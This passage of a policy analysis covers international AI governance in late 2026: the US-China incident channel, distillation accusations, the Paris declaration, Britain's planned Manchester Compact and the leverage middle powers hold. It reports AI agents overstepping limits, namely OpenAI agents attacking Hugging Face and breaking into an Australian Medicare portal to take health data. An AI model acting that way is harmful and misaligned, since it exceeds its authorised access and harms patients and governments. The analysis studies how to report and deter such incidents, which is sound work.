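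Chinese officials may find this separation less convincing. The rule applies based on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of how safely it behaves, so a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards would need a licence and a careless American one would not. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. Global Times quoted He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, as saying the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage. China could retaliate with the AI export controls it proposed in October, though it drafted them before the American rule appeared.

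The customer checks could eventually help verify an agreement to limit large training runs. Verification would require knowing who uses which chips, and data centres that keep records of their customers would be easier to inspect. For now, the records help Washington enforce its own restrictions, and China has no comparable information about American computing power.

### Accusations from both sides

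American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to gain some of that model's abilities at a much lower cost. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models this way. Distillation is hard to police because the copier can look like an ordinary customer who asks many questions.

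If the two governments counted copied or stolen models as incidents, these accusations might fill the incident channel with commercial complaints, and officials could become slower to respond to an emergency. A separate line for intellectual property disputes would avoid this, but the 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft shows how quickly such disputes become arguments about trade.

Bessent went further on 20 November and said any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous, Frudd reported. That can't be right, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. An American official who believed only Chinese models cause such incidents would see little reason to build a channel for reporting incidents caused by American models.

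Chinese officials and state media have been suspicious of American motives too. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower AI development, they accused him of spreading fear to help the United States. Trump dismissed similar warnings as a conspiracy to help China. Both governments later softened their language, according to ChinaTechNews. But anyone proposing a slowdown still has to overcome each side's belief that the other would benefit.

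### How each commitment could fail

The commitments differ in how clearly anyone could tell that a government had broken them.

| Commitment | Where it is recorded | What would break it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Accounts from both governments | Letting an AI system decide to launch | Neither side can inspect the other's command system |
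| Regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Texts from both governments | Failing to meet | It depends on the trade talks |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Texts from both governments | Staying silent about an incident | Nobody has defined an incident, and companies will often know first |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Unclear | There is no agreed text |
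| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | Nothing that anyone could identify | The content is unknown |

A government could break the promise to report incidents by saying nothing, and the other side would find out only if it traced the attack itself. American companies and journalists have published a good deal about OpenAI's incidents, so Beijing can learn about many American failures even if Washington doesn't report them. Less public information exists about failures at Chinese developers. If both governments used the channel honestly, the United States might therefore learn more from it than China would, which could make Chinese officials cautious about broad reporting duties.

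The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and because no treaty exists, a later president could end the dialogue without a formal withdrawal. The trade truce that supports the talks runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also be conducting the trade dispute.

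Other countries pose a smaller problem for the channel than they would for a limit on development. A warning about an American agent in a Chinese network is useful whether or not Russia has a similar arrangement. But the two governments can't explain an attack by a third country's agent, or by a criminal using an open-weight model. They could at least tell each other they weren't responsible and share what they knew.

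### The case for modest talks

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He said cooperation is difficult because China believes it can catch up with the United States. He still sees value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure that helps both governments understand the risks (VOA). Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks.

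The strongest reason for the channel is that both countries would benefit from it even if they trusted each other on nothing else. Neither wants to retaliate for an attack that the other government didn't order. The channel wouldn't require either to slow its developers down, and warning the victim of an accident is a small burden compared with a military or economic confrontation. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made a similar point about the September summit, which produced no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. At the summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could support the AI channel if an incident involved weapons.

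Regular meetings might make harder subjects easier to discuss. Once officials agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, they could use the same definition in safety tests. In an essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri proposed that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before they release a system. That would build on Bessent's offer to exchange testing methods without requiring either side to reveal its results. George Chen, a consultant who attended an APEC business meeting in Shenzhen, told Ng that governments may begin with easier subjects such as farm trade to show results and build trust. Incident reporting might serve the same purpose in AI, although after two years of talks, no one outside government can confirm that a channel is working.

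Critics can reasonably object that such talks let leaders appear to deal with AI risks while their developers continue without slowing down. Trump's talk of guardrails could reassure the public although nobody has explained what they are. But neither country has given up any capability in return for these promises, so neither would lose much if the other broke them. The talks would be more dangerous if officials cited them as a reason to delay domestic rules, because the talks depend on those rules to make companies report.

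Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so a bilateral announcement is more likely than a broad one. The two governments could make the channel more credible there by naming the offices that will run it, publishing a shared definition of an incident and announcing a date for a test message.

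## Agreements led by middle powers

Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer of their own, such as Canada, Britain, France and Australia. They can't make frontier AI safe just by regulating companies at home, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. AI incidents still affect them. In late 2026, several of them began working on agreements that wouldn't have to wait for the United States and China.

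### Intrusions in Australia and Canada

In September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told the UN General Assembly that OpenAI agents had hacked a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and stolen health data, according to the Armenian news site Mitk.am (2026). NDTV reported that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had broken into an Australian government data portal. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, rejected the description "rogue agent" and called the episode a cybercrime against a state.

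The Canadian government disclosed a different kind of intrusion on Monday 30 November. It had found unauthorised access to its networks, apparently with the help of AI tools. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the government confirmed the next day that the intruders had taken information and that the defence and foreign ministries were among the departments affected. The defence minister said on Wednesday that the incident was contained.

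Britain had a similar experience a week earlier, when an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions forced some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators hadn't established who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) adds that Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

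A duty on developers to notify governments would have helped Australia much more than Canada. The company that ran the agents in the Australian case had the records of what they did, whereas in the Canadian case an unknown attacker seems to have used AI as a tool, and the tool's developer may not know that its model was involved.

### What a notification duty would have required

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This puts the duty on the victim, who can report only what it has noticed. A duty on the AI developer could start before the victim notices an attack, because the developer can read its agents' logs.

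A developer's duty would raise much the same questions as the US-China incident channel. The Medicare case suggests these answers:

- *Who must report.* OpenAI is American, so the duty would have to cover foreign companies whose agents reach Australian computers.
- *What counts as an incident.* The rule would have to cover an agent that opens non-public files without permission, even if it damages nothing.
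- *When the clock starts.* With a 24-hour limit, a company that found signs of the intrusion at nine on Monday morning would have to send a first notice by nine on Tuesday.
- *What the notice contains.* Officials would need to know which files the agent opened, whether it copied them, where any copies were, and how it got in.

The notice should also give the date the company first suspected the intrusion. Without that date, a government can't tell whether the company reported at once or waited for weeks. Early notice would have let officials close the gap, preserve evidence and warn patients, though it couldn't have prevented the theft.

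Enforcement is the weak point of these agreements. Australia could fine a company's local business or exclude it from public contracts, but it would have more trouble getting logs held in California if the company refused to hand them over.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026

Albanese's government had just joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland launched at the UN on 21 September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts 20 countries and the European Union as supporters, including Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Mitk.am counts 22 countries and says that Finland and Norway proposed a global system of oversight. Chatham House describes the statement as only a call to action, but thinks it may show that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate.

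Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 participants, some by video, for talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
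- four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but none of their countries is on this list. Google, Meta and the Chinese government didn't sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration remains open to new signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

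The declaration makes three main commitments. The table combines the Canadian text with the account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

| Commitment | What the signatories promised | What they still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; a public repository of non-sensitive results in a standard format | The framework itself |
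| Responsibility | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify liability for large-scale harm, including harm across borders | The liability rules |
| Information sharing | Better early warning and reporting of serious incidents; confidential government channels for whistleblowers | Common standards for reporting, and whether to create a new international mechanism |

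All of this is voluntary. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or penalties. The declaration's strongest commitment is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but this covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a company has nothing to comply with where an authority has done neither. France or Canada could make the clause more demanding by formally recognising a common testing standard.

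None of the three commitments limits what a developer may train. In that respect they restrict companies less than the Seoul promises of 2024, which covered development as well as release. But the Paris signatories went further on whistleblowers and cross-border liability, both of which matter to a country harmed by a model built elsewhere.

The Medicare case shows how little the promise on incidents requires so far. OpenAI has now agreed to better early warning, but without a deadline it could wait a month to tell a government about a similar intrusion and still say it had kept the promise.

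### Carney's call for global frameworks

Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada has argued for wider rules at several meetings. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he said that "the absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk" and that he had discussed a possible framework with President Xi Jinping. He wanted governments, at a minimum, to develop ways of monitoring AI and to share lessons on responding to incidents. These measures would restrict nobody, which might help explain why he thought he could raise them with Xi.

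After the intrusion into Canadian networks, Carney said he had raised the problem with Presidents Trump and Macron and with Burnham, and that Canada would pursue it through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions. He acknowledged that the Trump administration disagreed, but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic supported such efforts. He expected the next six months to show whether the leading AI powers could agree on safety measures.

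Canada and Britain also renewed an AI security partnership in October that dates from 2024. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), they will develop compatible security standards, explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This gives them a confidential way to discuss results that are too dangerous to publish, but it is less useful for disagreements with Washington because the United States is part of the alliance.

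### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN on 22 September that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

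Downing Street's account sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third are the easiest to turn into rules, since an inspector can check whether a company met a deadline or let an evaluator in. The first would need agreed tests of human control. The fourth is an aim, and no test could show that a country had met it.

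Burnham gave much of the early work to AISI, which will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, work with companies on them, and offer its expertise to other countries. At his request, AISI also published a letter on the growing risks. It wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

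Politico interviewed officials, ministers and industry leaders about the plan, according to a summary by the Greek news site enikos.gr. Some people in government imagine two stages. Countries would first adopt technical standards, many already under discussion, and AI companies could largely supervise their own compliance. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One source compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that agree go ahead without the rest.

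The report also says Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them. An MP from his own party said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, said fully formed standards would take years to develop. The documents due before Miami are therefore more likely to start a negotiation than to give companies something they can follow immediately.

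The leaders are also due to sign in November 2027, which Burnham said would be too late to agree on safeguards. The Miami summit will have no separate session on AI, and a former British G20 negotiator expects the outline of an agreement to emerge only at officials' meetings between December and March.

The G20's record suggests that its members could agree on a text, but perhaps not a demanding one. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI governance never used the language of competition or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence of lasting cooperation, but it could also mean that members kept to subjects on which they had little to lose. The AI principles they adopted in 2019 were explicitly non-binding.

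Britain could also go ahead without American support. The G20 adopted a declaration with passages on AI in Johannesburg in 2025, although the United States stayed away and declined to join it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. That declaration dealt mainly with development and fair access. American participation matters much more for a safety compact, because most frontier developers are based in the United States.

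Britain's wish to keep Washington involved limits its part in agreements led by middle powers. It stayed out of the September call led by Norway and Finland, and a person familiar with the government's thinking told reporters that it feared alienating the White House by signing formal agreements, according to Mitk.am. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the EU would push the country aside. On the day of his UN speech, Burnham also announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI. Chatham House would like Britain to lead middle powers in coordinating, but they may hesitate to follow a government that doesn't sign their agreements.

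### What middle powers can bargain with

*Market access.* Developers want customers in Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan, so these countries can require them to follow safety rules to sell there. The countries have more leverage if they act together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that independent testing before release would cost a developer 4% of its worldwide profit. A country that supplies 3% of that profit can't insist on the tests, because the developer would lose less by leaving. Five such countries together supply 15%, so the developer would do better to accept their terms. But if its home government threatened a penalty worth 20% of its profit for sharing the model with testers, it would refuse all five.

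The EU's AI Act is the most developed use of this kind of power. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Countries outside the EU could copy these duties, which would let a company use the same report in each country.

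The Act's duties on developers depend on a model reaching the European market, so a system that a company uses only internally is harder to cover. The Act also directs incident reports to European authorities, which wouldn't have helped Australian officials unless Brussels passed the information on. A country that excludes a model also deprives its own hospitals and cyber defenders of it, and developers know this, so a threat to exclude one is less believable.

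The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan could in principle block sales to chipmakers whose customers ignored safety rules. Nobody else could quickly replace the machines, so this is probably the strongest pressure available to any middle power.

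Control over exports of chipmaking machines is also the hardest leverage to use. The machines go to factories in places such as Taiwan, which make chips for many developers at once, so a refusal to sell would hurt careful and careless developers alike. Factories would keep running the machines they already have, so the effect on AI developers might take years to appear. ASML also depends on American technology, which gives Washington influence over its exports. An agreed condition on future sales would be more believable than a threat to stop them, but Japan hasn't joined the Netherlands in signing even the voluntary Paris text.

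The UK's AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that other governments took an interest when AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April. In May, AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share information and research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two will also develop common testing practices.

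Expertise attracts partners and can shape a standard, because a government with tested methods can offer a draft while others are still deciding what to measure. But expertise doesn't force developers to cooperate. AISI's agreements with companies are voluntary and didn't protect its early access to new models in the autumn. Specialised companies are useful in a similar way. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Britain could use its strengths in AI for science and in chip design, including start-ups such as Fractile and OLIX, as something to offer the United States.

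Developers need land, electricity and permits to build data centres, and a host government can attach conditions to all of them. In September 2025, American companies promised large investments in Britain. Kirkwood (2025), in *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy*, lists £22 billion from Microsoft, including a supercomputer with more than 23,000 advanced chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, 23,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 126 days. A host could therefore have frontier-scale training on its own territory, and could require the operator to keep records of large runs or accept the sensors and network taps that an agreement might later need.

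But the companies can build elsewhere. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, and governments that want investment compete to attract the rest. Britain's deal was reportedly on hold by July 2026, as Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) noted. Kirkwood is mainly concerned that such investment ties Britain more closely to American companies. A government that hopes for more investment will hesitate to impose strict conditions alone, so host countries would do better to agree on common ones.

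Governments can write a duty to notify into procurement contracts without passing a new law. Canada's health ministry, for example, could require every AI supplier to report unauthorised access by its agents within 24 hours, whichever government was the victim, and to accept a penalty for failing to report. The duty would bind only suppliers, and a company could avoid it by declining a small contract. Joint purchasing would make the contracts larger and harder to decline. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* mentions that Canadian firms can already bid for contracts in a £150 billion European defence scheme, and it urges Canada and Britain to combine their resources and standards. The two countries could start by putting the same safety clauses in their AI contracts.

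Some analysts would rather make middle powers less dependent on foreign AI. *Capability club* recommends that the EU and countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan pool the cost of developing frontier models. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from Chatham House, argues for national strategies to influence, develop and deploy AI. A capable model of their own would protect these countries from another sudden loss of access like the one in June. But developing one would take years and add another competitor to the race, which usually makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

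### Whether rules without Washington and Beijing matter

Critics of these efforts argue that rules without the United States and China do not bind anyone who matters. None of the six governments that signed in Paris has a leading frontier developer. Britain is in a weak position even for a middle power. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle powerhouse* argues that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American support, lacks the scale to resist pressure from the countries it depends on for AI.

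Middle powers also tend to join American schemes when they have none of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* gives Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, as an example. Japan and South Korea joined early despite growing distrust of Washington, and the EU followed in June after France initially opposed it.

The usual reply is that developers have to take these markets' rules seriously because they sell into them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although their own government didn't, but this is only modest evidence because signing required little of them. The interruption of AISI's access is stronger evidence, and it points the other way. Britain is the world's third-largest AI market, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, yet the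 companies accepted Washington's request to keep new models from British testers. Their arrangement with Britain was only voluntary, so complying broke no British law, while refusing would have put them at odds with their own government. A legal duty to Britain would at least have given them a reason to object.

The objection is strongest against limits on development. A middle power can refuse to let a company sell a model, but it can't stop the company from training one in Texas or using it internally. It also can't easily control a Chinese open-weight model, because people can use it without buying anything from the developer.

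Incident reporting is more promising because the US government has less reason to object to it. A developer can tell the Australian government that its agent opened certain files without handing over a model or revealing how capable it is, and the US government has begun to demand such reports too. Britain was considering a legal duty to report incidents in October, according to Chatham House, and the EU already has one. If Australia, Canada and Britain adopted the same definition, deadline and form, a developer that did business in all three would have to comply even if the US and China had not agreed to the rule. Such a rule would have given Australian officials a right to prompt warning about the Medicare incident. It would have done little for Canada unless a developer had recognised its own model in the attack.
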